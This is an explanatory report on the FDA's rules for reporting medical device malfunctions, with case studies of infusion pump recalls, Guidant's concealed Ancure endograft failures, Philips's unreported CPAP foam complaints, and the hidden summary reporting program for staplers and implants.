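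The FDA treated key bounce as a serious danger because of the harm it could cause, and cited no injury it had already caused. In a statement that the Department of Veterans Affairs attached to its alert to hospitals, the company said it knew of no patient whom the fault had directly harmed (VA, 2006). But *Cardinal Stops Production of Defective Drug Pump* (FDAnews, 2006) linked the oversensitive keypad to at least two deaths, crediting the website News Inferno and giving no details. This report is weak evidence, but it makes it unsafe to conclude that the fault hurt nobody.

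It is also unclear whether the malfunction rule led to the discovery. When the FDA explained the recall and the seizure, it cited its inspection and laboratory tests and did not mention medical device reports. According to DOTmed's *Cardinal Health 303, Inc. Signs Amended Consent Decree With FDA*, the company had failed to set up and maintain procedures for investigating complaints that its pumps had malfunctioned. The FDA got the decree extended to all of the company's infusion pumps.

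### What the FDA asked of new pumps

In April 2010, the FDA issued draft guidance for pump manufacturers and told them all in a letter that they might need to do more risk assessment before it cleared a new or modified pump. It also offered to have its own experts check their software code for errors. The FDA published the final guidance in December 2014.

Most of these pumps reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The FDA now recommended that the submission include a "safety assurance case", whose main elements are a claim about the pump, evidence for the claim, and an argument that the evidence is good enough. For key bounce, the company might claim that the keypad records each press only once. Its evidence might be tests in which people press the keys at different angles and with different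 force, and it would then argue that those tests cover how nurses use the pump.

The guidance has long tables of hazards for companies to consider. They list possible causes of a wrong dose, such as a failure of the pump's protection against key bounce or a user striking a key twice. They also include batteries that run down unnoticed and warnings so frequent that users ignore them. The FDA wanted companies to test their designs with representative users in the setting where people would use the pump, such as at home.

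The FDA also told companies designing new pumps to look for hazards in complaints and medical device reports on similar pumps, and its reviewers use data from pumps already on the market to check a company's safety arguments. This is one of the better uses for a report of a harmless failure, since a company can learn from a competitor's faulty battery before it designs its own pump.

The FDA also said it might inspect a factory before clearing a pump, and withhold clearance if it found serious violations. The inspection would cover the company's procedures for reporting malfunctions. Under the guidance, a fail-safe feature does not remove a company's reporting obligations, so a malfunction may be reportable even if the pump detects the fault and stops safely.

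Legally, most of this was advice. In 2010, the FDA planned to turn the draft into a binding regulation for both existing and new pumps, but the 2014 guidance was still nonbinding. A company could use another approach if it met the requirements of the law. But because the FDA decides whether to clear a pump, companies have a strong reason to follow its advice.

For older pumps, the FDA had to rely on other powers. Baxter's Colleague pumps had undergone several Class I recalls for problems such as swelling batteries and unexpected shutdowns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010). In April 2010, Baxter proposed to start its latest round of corrections in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA rejected that schedule and ordered Baxter to recall and destroy all Colleague pumps. Its authority to do so came from a 2006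 consent decree with Baxter, so the order was not a result of the new initiative.

### Recalls after the initiative

The recall figures don't clearly show that the initiative made pumps safer. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, which covers 2001 to 2017, reports that the number of recalls rose until 2006, fell for five years and then peaked in 2013. The years 2012 to 2015 account for 53 percent of the total. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* reports that 10 of 32 FDA device recalls in 2020 involved infusion pumps, though it presumably counts only the most serious class of recall.

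More recalls could mean that pumps were getting worse, or that the FDA and the companies were finding more of the faults that pumps had always had. The decline after 2013 is also hard to interpret. It began before the final guidance came out, but companies had been able to read the draft since 2010.

The faults themselves are more discouraging. In August 2020, the medical technology company BD recalled 264,746 Alaris pump modules and replacement parts because their keys could stick or stop responding, according to the FDA's *Becton Dickinson CareFusion 303, Inc. Recalls Alaris™ System Pump Module*. In April 2021, the FDA announced another recall of the same model for the same problem, covering 145,492 devices, according to ONS Voice, a publication for cancer nurses. MedTech Dive reported that Zyno Medical shipped pumps with software that had not undergone verification and validation testing.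 Smiths Medical had to update the instructions for two pumps after problems that included false blockage alarms, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for two Smiths Medical infusion pumps*.

These are much the same problems the FDA described in 2010. But not all the recalls are a fair test of its advice on new designs. *Class 1 Device Recall Alaris Pump Module Model 8100* (2012), the FDA's record of an earlier recall of the BD module, lists the module under a clearance number from 1995, long before the guidance.

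On its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* page, the FDA considers its three planned actions a success: more requirements for manufacturers, help with better designs, and more awareness among users. Completing these actions doesn't show whether patients were safer. That would require injury rates for old and new pumps, which the reports can't supply.

### What the malfunction reports added

If the FDA had required reports only of deaths and serious injuries, it would still have received almost 20,000 over the five years, or about 11 a day. That should have been enough to show that infusion pumps had a serious problem, so the initiative does not prove that the FDA needed reports of harmless failures.

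The malfunction reports nearly tripled the number of events the agency could study. They may have revealed faults that had not yet hurt anyone, or helped engineers work out why a known fault occurred. But we can't tell which from the FDA's published analysis, because it lists the most common problems across all the reports without showing which appeared mainly in malfunction reports.

It also doesn't show whether the malfunction reports came first. That would require knowing, for each fault, the dates of the first malfunction report, the first injury report and the action by the FDA or the company. A researcher could try to reconstruct some of these dates from MAUDE, at least for distinctive faults such as key bounce. The results would depend on how promptly and accurately companies had reported, and the FDA's 2010 notice described systemic problems with adverse event reporting for pumps.

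Individual recalls are better evidence for requiring companies to report malfunctions that hurt no one. Before the 2020 recall, BD had received 976 complaints about the keys, roughly one for every 270 devices it recalled, and no reports of injury or death. The FDA still put the recall in Class I, because a patient on a life-sustaining drug could die if a nurse could not change the infusion. If the rule had covered only malfunctions that caused harm, BD could have received all 976 complaints without having to report any of them to the FDA.

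Even here, the role of the reporting rule is uncertain. BD started the recall, and it would have had the complaints in its own files even without a duty to report them. That duty makes it harder for a company to ignore such complaints, because the FDA can see them too, but it's unclear from the recall notice whether this affected BD's decision.

Two recent problems with Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump show where the choice of trigger would matter. One was a set of software faults that could delay or interrupt treatment. The company had reported two serious injuries linked to them by November 18, 2025, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall*. The other was a battery fault that could shut the pump down unexpectedly. In 2026, the FDA advised hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in until a software update was ready. As of April 30, the company had reported no serious injuries or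 deaths from this fault. A harm trigger would have required reports about the software faults only after they had injured someone, and no reports about the battery fault.

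## Two manufacturers that did not report malfunctions

Under the malfunction rule, the FDA learns about a sticking key or a failing battery only if the manufacturer files a report. EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device company Guidant, knew it had to report failures of its device for repairing the aorta but hid most of them. Philips Respironics received complaints for about a decade about foam crumbling inside its breathing machines, and says it had decided they did not need reporting. In both cases the FDA got only a small fraction of the reports. It could not have told from the number of reports alone whether a company was lying, mistaken or making a reliable device.

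### How the Ancure device jammed

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery, and it can kill if it bursts. The traditional repair requires opening the abdomen. The Ancure Endograft System, which the FDA approved in September 1999, let surgeons instead pass a fabric graft through the thigh and up into the aorta, where wire hooks held it in place.

The delivery system that carried the graft could break or get stuck inside the patient. The surgeon might then have to open the abdomen after all, cut into the aorta, remove the device and repair the aneurysm. In a notice to doctors, the FDA (2001) described the newer procedure as an option for people at high risk from open surgery, so a jam could lead to open surgery on patients who were less likely to survive it.

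The company's sales representatives told surgeons they could instead break the device's handle and pull out the catheters inside it one at a time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2003), a sales representative had helped devise this technique, nobody had tested it, and the company had trained neither the surgeons nor its own representatives to use it. The representatives suggested it to avoid emergency conversions to open surgery, which the company would have had to report.

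Under the malfunction rule, the manufacturer still had to report a jam if the surgeon freed the device this way, because the next jammed device might not come free. If only harm had triggered reporting, the technique could have prevented the injury and so removed the duty to report. The FDA would then not have learned about the defect or the untested remedy.

### What the company knew and what it reported

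TMJ Implants had argued that it knew too little about its 17 events to report them. EndoVascular Technologies could not have made that argument, because a sales representative attended every operation as a condition of FDA approval. The company also repeatedly tabulated the failures and sent the results to its officials.

Between September 1999 and March 2001, the company sold 7,632 devices and filed 172 medical device reports. It later admitted withholding another 2,628, or 94 percent of the reports it should have filed. If it had followed the rule, the FDA would have received about five reports a day instead of one every three days.

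The withheld events included 12 deaths and 57 emergency conversions to open surgery, which together make up less than 3 percent of the total. The deaths were associated with the device's use, but a malfunction may not have caused all 12. Other events may also have involved injuries, since the company told the FDA in 2001 that it had failed to report cases of severe vessel damage. But *Guidant Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to 10 Felony Counts*, a California Healthline digest of newspaper coverage, reports that Guidant's A. Jay Graf said most of the events did not injure patients. If Graf was right, most of the evidence that the delivery system was failing came from events that only a harmless-failure trigger covers.

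Graf also said that Guidant could have avoided reporting thousands of incidents by changing the device's labeling to reflect the problems. That is doubtful, because the 1984 exemption for malfunctions described in the labeling had ended before Ancure went on sale. A device that failed about one time in three was also not working as intended, even if its label warned of the failures.

### Seven employees write to the FDA

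The FDA had a chance to find the problem in July 2000, when an inspector visited the company and asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction. The company handed over a list of 55, although it knew of hundreds.

After a patient died in an operation where the surgeon used the handle-breaking technique, a group of employees concluded that the company had to tell the FDA about it. The company did not, and its representatives kept describing the technique to surgeons. In October 2000, seven employees wrote anonymously to the FDA. According to the FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* (2003), two anonymous letters and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office started the criminal investigation.

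The company then authorized its own investigation, which found that some of the employees' allegations were accurate. In March 2001 it stopped selling Ancure and told the FDA about the handle-breaking and 2,623 of the missing reports. The device returned to the market that August with new warnings and instructions.

On June 12, 2003, EndoVascular Technologies pleaded guilty to ten felonies. Nine were for shipping a misbranded device, and the tenth was for making false statements to the FDA, based on the list of 55 complaints. The company agreed to pay $92.4 million, of which $49 million settled claims that it had caused Medicare and other federal health programs to pay for the devices. The total exceeded the company's 2002 sales of aneurysm products, which BioWorld put at about $63 million. BioWorld also quoted Guidant's chief executive, Ronald Dollens, as saying that the subsidiary had "intentionally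 failed to report" what it knew. Guidant discontinued Ancure about a week after the plea.

In 2010, Guidant itself pleaded guilty over unreported defibrillator problems and agreed to pay more than $296 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

### Foam in the air path

Nobody disputes that Ancure's failures were reportable. The Philips case is harder to judge because the failure developed slowly and its effects on patients are still disputed.

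CPAP machines are a common treatment for sleep apnea, in which a sleeping person's breathing repeatedly stops and starts. They blow pressurized air through a mask to keep the throat open. From 2008, Philips put a polyester-based polyurethane foam in its CPAP machines, the related BiPAP machines and many of its ventilators to make them quieter. This foam can break down in heat and humidity, and patients spent hours at a time breathing air that had passed it.

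Philips found foam particles in a returned machine in June 2010, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. Other complaints described black shavings, dust or a sticky substance, and by the end of 2014 there were more than 500 complaints. Many did not mention foam, and dust can get into a machine from the room, so they were more ambiguous than reports of a device stuck in an artery.

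By late 2015, Philips Respironics had more evidence of the cause. It knew that another Philips company, in Japan, had begun replacing a foam-lined part in Trilogy ventilators after complaints there, and it had written to its foam supplier about the problem. The supplier replied in August 2016 that the foam was likely to degrade, and laboratory tests that year found the same.

### "Unlikely" to cause harm

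Philips opened a preliminary investigation in April 2018, after degraded foam got into the motor and air path of Trilogy ventilators and caused at least one to fail. In June, a health hazard evaluation based on 17 complaints rated harm to patients as "unlikely," which the company's scale defined as possible but improbable. Five days later, Philips closed the investigation without opening a formal corrective action.

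According to the evaluation, particles would have to get through the machine, a humidifier and the tubing, and a bacterial filter would stop them if the patient used one. The airway lining would trap most of the rest for the patient to cough up, and immune cells in the lungs would clear the smallest.

FDA inspectors who read the evaluation in 2021 objected that the ventilators can run without a humidifier or a filter. They also pointed out that the evaluation assumed healthy lungs, which people on ventilators often lack. And it did not consider patients with a tracheostomy, who breathe through an opening in the neck, bypassing much of the airway that was supposed to trap the particles.

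Evaluating a hazard and deciding whether to report a malfunction are different tasks, but they raise overlapping questions. A rating of "possible but improbable" would not by itself excuse a company from reporting, because a 1 in 20 chance of serious harm, for example, is improbable but not remote.

Philips also told technicians to replace the foam parts in Trilogy ventilators as preventive maintenance, without notifying the FDA. The inspectors considered this a correction that reduced a risk to health, which the company had to report under a separate rule. If they were right, the foam failures were probably also reportable as malfunctions, because a malfunction that leads to such a correction meets one of the FDA's five criteria.

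The 2018 investigation left out the CPAP and BiPAP machines, although they contained the same foam. From 2014 to 2017, Philips had received about 80 foam complaints about its other machines and only 30 about Trilogy ventilators. The similar-device rule might not have helped, because a home CPAP machine and a ventilator may differ in both intended use and product code, in which case the rule treats them separately even if the same material fails in both.

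The evidence got worse in January 2019, when a DreamStation, the company's best-known CPAP machine, exceeded the limits for formaldehyde in two emissions tests. Philips opened a formal corrective action that June. An assessment from December 2020 concluded that degraded foam posed "a significant biological risk" to patients, possibly including cancer. Two hazard evaluations begun in late 2020, which ProPublica obtained, found that the foam and its chemicals could cause life-threatening injury and rated the risk "UNACCEPTABLE."

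Philips told investors about the problem in April 2021 and on June 14 announced a recall that eventually covered about 15 million devices. A good-faith mistake could explain the 2018 evaluation, but it is a much less plausible explanation for withholding foam complaints after the company's own staff had called the risk unacceptable.

### How many complaints were there?

Published counts of the complaints range from 30 to 222,000 because they measure different things.

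| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reports of foam breakdown that Philips filed from 2011 to April 2021 | FDA |
| 1,254 | Complaints from 2014 to April 2021 that Philips confirmed were related to foam | FDA inspection |
| More than 3,700 | Complaints over 11 years that Philips withheld, most of which it later labeled as foam degradation | ProPublica |
| More than 222,000 | Complaints since 2008 containing any of eight words, such as "foam," "airway" or "black" | FDA inspection |

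The largest number is the least informative. Royal Philips's chief executive objected that it came from a very broad search, as Medtech Insight's *‘A Very Broad Search’* (2021) reported, and searching complaints about breathing machines for "airway" will certainly find many unrelated to foam. But the company's own count was too low because it left out 7 of the 17 complaints from the 2018 investigation.

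Philips also searched the FDA's public database in early 2021 and found three reports of foam problems in Trilogy ventilators over ten years, although its own 2018 file had at least 14 complaints with matching reports. Missing reports like these makes it harder for a company to notice a trend.

The inspectors visited on 21 days between August and November 2021 and listed eight observations, which are not final agency findings. The observations covered risk analysis, corrective action, management and other matters. None was for failing to file medical device reports, although the FDA later told ProPublica that Philips had held numerous complaints it should have submitted.

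Besides the 30 reports about foam, Philips sent the FDA hundreds of others about its breathing machines, and scores of those mentioned contamination. ProPublica found no evidence that the agency acted on any of the reports before the recall. The FDA replied that contamination could have come from outside the machines, and that the complaints about foam had not indicated harm to any patient. The first explanation is reasonable, but the second is odd for an agency that requires reports of harmless failures so that it can act before anyone is hurt.

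### From 30 reports to 116,000

Reports increased sharply after the recall. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024) gives a total of more than 116,000 between April 2021 and September 2023, including 561 reports of deaths. The busiest period was May to July 2022, with more than 48,000 reports. None of the 30 earlier reports had mentioned an injury or death.

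The number of reports rose because Philips was filing old complaints and because patients who had never heard of the foam now had a reason to connect it with a cough or a cancer, not because the machines had become thousands of times more dangerous. The total includes voluntary reports from patients and health workers as well as the company's own.

The surge does show how much a company's silence can distort the record. Anyone searching the database for foam problems before April 2021 would have found almost nothing. After that, publicity prompted so many reports that it was hard to tell illnesses caused by the foam from illnesses people would have had anyway.

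### Philips's account, and the later tests

Philips (2021) described the earlier foam complaints as limited in number and said it had evaluated and addressed them case by case. It told ProPublica that it had originally decided the withheld complaints did not need reporting, and that it filed them later "out of an abundance of caution." It also said that it learned only in early 2021 that the problem might be significant, and that it announced the recall shortly afterwards.

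Reviewing complaints one at a time is a poor way to spot slow deterioration. Black dust in one machine could be dirt, and a reviewer who looks only at that machine may reasonably close the file. The pattern appears when someone puts the complaints together, as Philips did in April 2021, when it found 1,254 of them.

Philips has since argued that the foam is less dangerous than it first feared. Philips (2022) explained that it had assumed a reasonable worst case at the time of the recall because it had little data. Later tests of first-generation DreamStation machines that had not been exposed to ozone cleaners found that they emitted volatile chemicals at levels the company did not expect to cause long-term health problems. Some owners did use ozone cleaners, which appeared to speed up the foam's breakdown, but the FDA blamed the machines rather than the cleaners.

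The company also cited two independent studies that found no higher risk of cancer among users of Philips machines than among users of other brands. One followed 6,903 Canadian patients with sleep apnea, of whom 1,220 used Philips machines. The other followed 4,447 patients in France, including 1,648 Philips users, for a median of 7.2 years. These studies are better evidence about cancer than the reports in the FDA's database because they compare similar patients. They are not conclusive, since the Canadian researchers did not know how regularly people used their machines, and the French team said that a longer and larger study could give a firmer answer.

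More worryingly, the foam tested positive for genotoxicity in the laboratory, meaning it can damage the genetic material in cells, which may lead to cancer. Philips said an outside assessment had still found the machines unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Three experts who reviewed the laboratory results for ProPublica rejected that conclusion.

Even if Philips turns out to be right about the health risk, it would not follow that the company was right to withhold the complaints. A company has to decide within 30 days whether to report, using the information it has. In 2018 Philips knew that foam was crumbling in the air supply of ventilator patients, and it did not yet have the reassuring emissions results, which came from a testing program that began after the recall. Earlier reports might have led the FDA to ask for those tests years sooner, which would have helped Philips too if the foam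 was safe.

### Settlements and court orders

In September 2023, Philips agreed to pay at least $479 million to reimburse customers and others for the cost of the machines. It later agreed to pay about $1 billion to people who said the machines had injured them. According to MM+M, the proposed settlement would effectively end more than 700 lawsuits. ProPublica's *With Every Breath* also reports that Philips reached an agreement with the Justice Department that requires new safeguards, and that the company decided to stop selling sleep apnea machines in the United States.

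These are large consequences, but most of the money went to claims over defective machines and injuries. As of December 2023, the FDA had not penalized Philips for filing reports late. Federal prosecutors had subpoenaed the company about events before the recall, but it had never faced criminal charges for late reporting.

### Which safeguards catch which failure

Inspection did little to uncover concealment in the Ancure case, because the inspector relied on the company for the list of complaints. An inspector can reduce that risk by searching the complaint files directly, but first needs a reason to be suspicious. In this case, employees provided that reason by writing to the FDA. Federal law can also reward people who come forward, because the False Claims Act lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. One such suit led the dental company Dentsply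 to pay $600,000 in 2003. Dentsply had not reported any of the fractured teeth and other injuries that dentists linked to its cement.

Prosecution is also better suited to concealment than to honest error. The Ancure records showed that managers knew about the failures, and the false list showed that the company meant to mislead the FDA. A company that honestly misjudges a malfunction leaves no such evidence of intent, but the FDA can still seek civil penalties if the judgment was reckless, as it did against TMJ Implants.

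Inspection is a more promising safeguard against a bad judgment than whistleblowing. Companies that use the medical-judgment exception must keep their reasoning on file, and the weaknesses in Philips's 2018 evaluation were plain once an outsider read it. But inspectors read it only after the recall. Employees who agree with a decision have nothing to expose, and those who disagree may not know that it broke any rule. Former Philips engineers and safety supervisors did tell ProPublica that senior officials had repeatedly dismissed the foam problem, but their accounts also came after the recall.

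ProPublica found that the FDA's device inspections began to fall in 2018, before the pandemic made them difficult, and that its warning letters to device companies dropped from 217 in 2012 to 27 in 2022. The FDA also directed manufacturers to replace the date they first learned of an event when they updated a report. The agency kept the original versions but did not show them in its public database, so outsiders could not easily see how late a report had been.

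Criminal cases are rare, and many involve harm to patients. Olympus pleaded guilty in 2018 to withholding reports about duodenoscopes, which doctors had linked to infection outbreaks, although the company said its disclosure failures were not tied to injuries. In 2026, a former executive of ExThera Medical admitted concealing patient deaths from the FDA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the company agreed to forfeit about $5.7 million. The case against three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics may come closest to a prosecution over a malfunction alone. The department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Charged with Conspiracy, Wire Fraud* accuses them of hiding a fault that gave falsely low lead test results for tens of thousands of children and other patients.

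BD, whose infusion pump keys stuck, fared much better. It filed about 25,000 pump reports late, some about events as far back as 2010, and said it had turned them over after an FDA inspection in 2020. BD said none of those events injured or killed anyone. ProPublica listed it among the companies that had escaped a penalty.

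## Summary reporting: millions of events moved out of public view

BD was late with its pump reports, but other companies kept far more events out of the public database with the FDA's permission. Under alternative summary reporting, which ran from 1997 to 2019, manufacturers with an exemption reported malfunctions and serious injuries to the agency in periodic spreadsheets that the public could not see. The FDA closed the program after journalists revealed its size. A newer program still lets companies combine malfunction reports, but the combined records are public.

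### Too many reports of the same failure

A company normally has to report a malfunction each time it happens, so a common fault in a widely used device produces many nearly identical reports. The first few may alert the FDA to a defect, but after thousands of them, another adds little unless the fault is becoming more frequent or more harmful.

In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 KFF Health News investigation, former FDA official Larry Kessler said that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them so alike that reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing." The FDA's files hold about 63,000 device records for 1998, or about 350 a month for each of those reviewers. The backlog of malfunction reports that GAO criticized dates from about the same time.

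Kessler proposed that companies list well-understood events in a spreadsheet, which reviewers could scan for new problems and sudden increases. The program began in 1997. It started with about 30 firms, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. The FDA issued guidance on the program in October 2000. At first the FDA published the list of exempted devices, but it later stopped, and Kessler told reporters he did not know why.

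A company had to ask the FDA for an exemption, which the agency can grant from any reporting requirement in Part 803. In its request, the company described the kinds of events it wanted to summarize. It then sent a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, with one row for each event. Each row gave the maker, the model, the date the company learned of the event, whether it was a malfunction or a serious injury, and codes for what had gone wrong, but no written account of what happened.

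Codes alone can be hard to interpret. The FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2017), the proposal for the newer program, gives the example of a report with one code for corrosion and another for an electrical fault. The corrosion might have caused the fault, or the reverse, or the connection might be unclear. The FDA said its own staff understood the spreadsheets well enough, but they also had the descriptions from the companies' requests, whereas outsiders would have had only the codes.

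Companies could not use the spreadsheets to report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to. The one exception was sudden death from cardiac arrest in patients who had received certain surgical heart valves at least five years earlier. If a company included an ineligible event, the FDA's standard practice was to require a separate public report. The agency revoked some exemptions when companies kept making the same mistake.

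The program also covered serious injuries, and by 2018 injury reports far outnumbered malfunction reports. KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* cites FDA figures of more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports for the first nine months of that year. About four in five of these reports therefore involved patients who may have been hurt by a device. A law that required companies to report only events that may have harmed someone would still have covered those cases, and the public still would not have seen the details.

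### What reporters found, and what the FDA released

KFF Health News pieced the program together from passing references in public records and months of questions to the FDA. It found that at least 1.1 million events had gone into the hidden files since 2016. The FDA confirmed that about 100 devices had been part of the program over the years. Companies filed about 481,000 hidden reports in 2017 alone. The public files for that year have about 939,000 device records, roughly two for every hidden report.

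Many people who relied on the public database did not know it was incomplete. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had never heard of the program. Neither had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on safety. Matthew Baretich, an engineer who helps Denver-area health systems decide what equipment to buy, regularly read the public reports and did not recognize the program's name. Anyone could request the hidden reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the FDA estimated a 22-month wait for one of the reporters' requests.

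The secrecy could also distort competition. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said that a sales representative could print out the public reports on a rival's product and show them to a doctor. A company with an exemption would have fewer public reports on its products, so they would look safer than those of a competitor that reported every event publicly.

The FDA announced in May 2019 that it would end the program and formally ended it in June. According to Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, the agency had granted 108 exemptions to individual manufacturers since 1997. It revoked the last 13, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes.

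The FDA also posted the old data, more than six million records. The public files hold about 7.7 million device records for 1999 to 2018, so the release nearly doubled what outsiders could see, though some events appear more than once because companies sent corrections. The new material was awkward to use because it came as one compressed file per year, separate from MAUDE. Lenz (2019) noted in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency* that only the years from 2017 on were searchable, through "companion" reports that the FDA had begun to require, each giving the total number of events in a quarter. The FDA did not add codes for what had happened to patients until February 2022.

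According to Brennan (2019), *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, the FDA said it had not published the spreadsheets sooner because their format was incompatible with its public database, MAUDE. That explains why they were not in MAUDE, but not why the FDA couldn't post them as separate files, which it eventually did.

The FDA did not say it would end some other exemptions. One lets a company facing mass litigation file a single public injury report and send the agency a spreadsheet of the injuries alleged in lawsuits, which in one case listed 1,175. Eight makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs, sent nearly 12,000 injury reports this way in 2017. When FDA advisers met in February 2019 to review one type of mesh, officials presented 476 adverse events from 2017 but left out the litigation reports. The FDA said those reports had too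 little detail to judge their relevance. It later ordered companies to stop selling that type of mesh anyway.

Another exemption covers events, including deaths, that companies learn about from patient registries. Since 2016, Edwards Lifesciences had used summaries to report more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve. The company said this avoided duplicate reports, because the registry already tracks every patient who has the valve.

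By law, companies can still ask for exemptions. In May 2019, the FDA said it would attach conditions to future exemptions so that the data are available online (Brennan 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*). But Kenner reported in 2026 that the FDA had never made some of the exemptions themselves public.

### Surgical staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue inside the body and seals the cut edges with staples. If it cuts a large blood vessel and fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death in minutes.

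Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found nothing, then surveyed leading surgeons. More than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He wrote about these "unacknowledged" failures in a surgical journal in 2013, still unaware that the FDA had thousands of reports of them.

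Covidien, a leading stapler maker that is now part of Medtronic, had an exemption. Ethicon, its main competitor, said it had not used one. The table compares the public and hidden reports in two ways. The first row comes from KFF Health News's original investigation, and the second combines its follow-up, *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, with the malfunction total in ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*.

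| Events counted | Public reports | Hidden reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stapler malfunctions and injuries, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| Stapler and staple malfunctions, 2011–2018 | About 42,000 | More than 56,000 |

The well-known 2016 comparison understates how much the public database contained. Companies filed many of their public reports under "staples" rather than "staplers," although experts told KFF Health News that these were two names for the same problem. A surgeon who searched for both could have found thousands of malfunctions, but still fewer than half of those the FDA knew about.

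Reports of deaths were public throughout, and all 412 that the FDA counted from 2011 to 2018 were in MAUDE. But surgeons could not see reports of a large share of the misfires that a colleague had noticed and repaired in time. Those reports would have helped a surgeon decide whether to have a clamp ready before firing the stapler.

People outside the FDA and the companies also couldn't see whether stapler failures were becoming more common. In 2004, S. Lori Brown, then at the FDA, published one of the few early accounts of the hidden reports. Stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 in the program's first 28 months, or about 180 a month. By 2016 they were filing around 800 a month. Surgeons may have been using many more staplers, but outsiders couldn't check whether that explained the increase.

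When the exemption ended, Medtronic's public reports of staple malfunctions or injuries jumped from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. A reader unaware of the exemption could easily have concluded that the company's staples had become much more dangerous.

### What the FDA did about staplers

Staplers lost their eligibility for hidden reporting in February 2019, but Medtronic said it had already stopped using its exemption in July 2017. On March 8, the day after the KFF Health News investigation appeared, the FDA wrote to health care providers about stapler safety. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that in the letter the FDA cited more than 41,000 individual reports since 2011 and acknowledged "many more" malfunctions reported in summaries.

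In April, the FDA proposed moving staplers for internal use out of class I, where they had been regulated alongside tongue depressors and bandages. A panel of advisers unanimously agreed in May, and MedTech Dive reported that Medtronic also supported the change. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) made the change final in October of that year. Companies now have to submit new staplers to the FDA before selling them, test them with representative users, and warn of specific risks on the label. The FDA had first proposed a warning against using staplers on large blood vessels such as the aorta. Some panel members thought this interfered with surgeons' judgment, and the final warning mentions only the aorta.

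Some commenters argued that the FDA should weigh the failures against the huge number of operations in which staplers work and save time. The FDA agreed that the benefits mattered but concluded that the general rules for class I devices were not enough.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to publicity. The agency had withdrawn the staplers' eligibility before the investigation came out, but reporters had been requesting records since the previous September. The FDA had been receiving these malfunction reports for well over a decade while staplers stayed in its lowest-risk class. Jack Mitchell of the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit, was surprised that the agency had not acted long before, since "they were the only ones who had this information."

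Mitchell's point is serious for the whole malfunction rule. The companies reported, and the FDA says it understood the reports, yet they did not lead to reclassification for years. Surgeons and researchers might have pressed the agency to act sooner if they had seen the same numbers.

Breast implants accounted for even more hidden reports, over 350,000 according to *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ had first revealed thousands of them in 2018, and the number grew as the FDA disclosed more. The FDA had a separate spreadsheet program for silicone implants, which it also ended in 2019. In March of that year, it gave advisers reviewing implant safety a full count of the previously unreported injuries and malfunctions.

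### The 2007 law and the program that followed

Congress had its own plan for repetitive reports, a 2007 statute that called for quarterly summaries of malfunctions in class I devices and in class II devices that are not permanent implants and do not support or sustain life. The FDA could keep a type of device under the ordinary rule if public health required it. In March 2011, the agency used that power to keep all of these devices under the ordinary rule until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out in *CDRH's Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) that the FDA had still not put the provision into effect.

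The FDA reasoned that even a low-risk device can malfunction in a way that needs attention within days, and that the agency may not know which device until the report arrives. Some commenters objected that the FDA's approach was inconsistent with the statute. They had a point, since Congress had made quarterly reporting the norm and the FDA had reversed that. But staplers illustrate the FDA's concern well. They were in class I until 2021, so the 2007 provision would have treated them as suitable for quarterly summaries unless the FDA singled them out.

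The FDA tested a summary format with volunteer companies in a pilot program announced in 2015. In 2017 it agreed with industry to expand the program as part of a deal on the fees companies pay the agency. The FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program for Manufacturers* (2018) put the new program into effect on August 17, 2018. The program covers more than 5,600 types of device, including some in the higher-risk groups that Congress had left under the ordinary rule. The FDA generally waits two years before considering a new product code for the program. Companies with eligible devices can join without applying or notifying the FDA.

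Participating companies must still file individual reports on:

- every death and serious injury;
- any event that requires a five-day report, and later malfunctions of the same kind until the FDA is satisfied with the remedy;
- malfunctions behind a recall that the company must report to the FDA, until the recall ends;
- the first malfunction of a type that the company has not reported before for that device;
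- malfunctions for which the FDA has asked for individual reports, either to deal with a public health issue or because the company broke the program's rules.

Industry commenters wanted the FDA to drop the recall condition, arguing that it duplicated other information and might discourage voluntary recalls. The FDA kept the condition because prompt reports help show whether a recall is working, but exempted the least serious class of recalls.

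### How one record can stand for 400 failures

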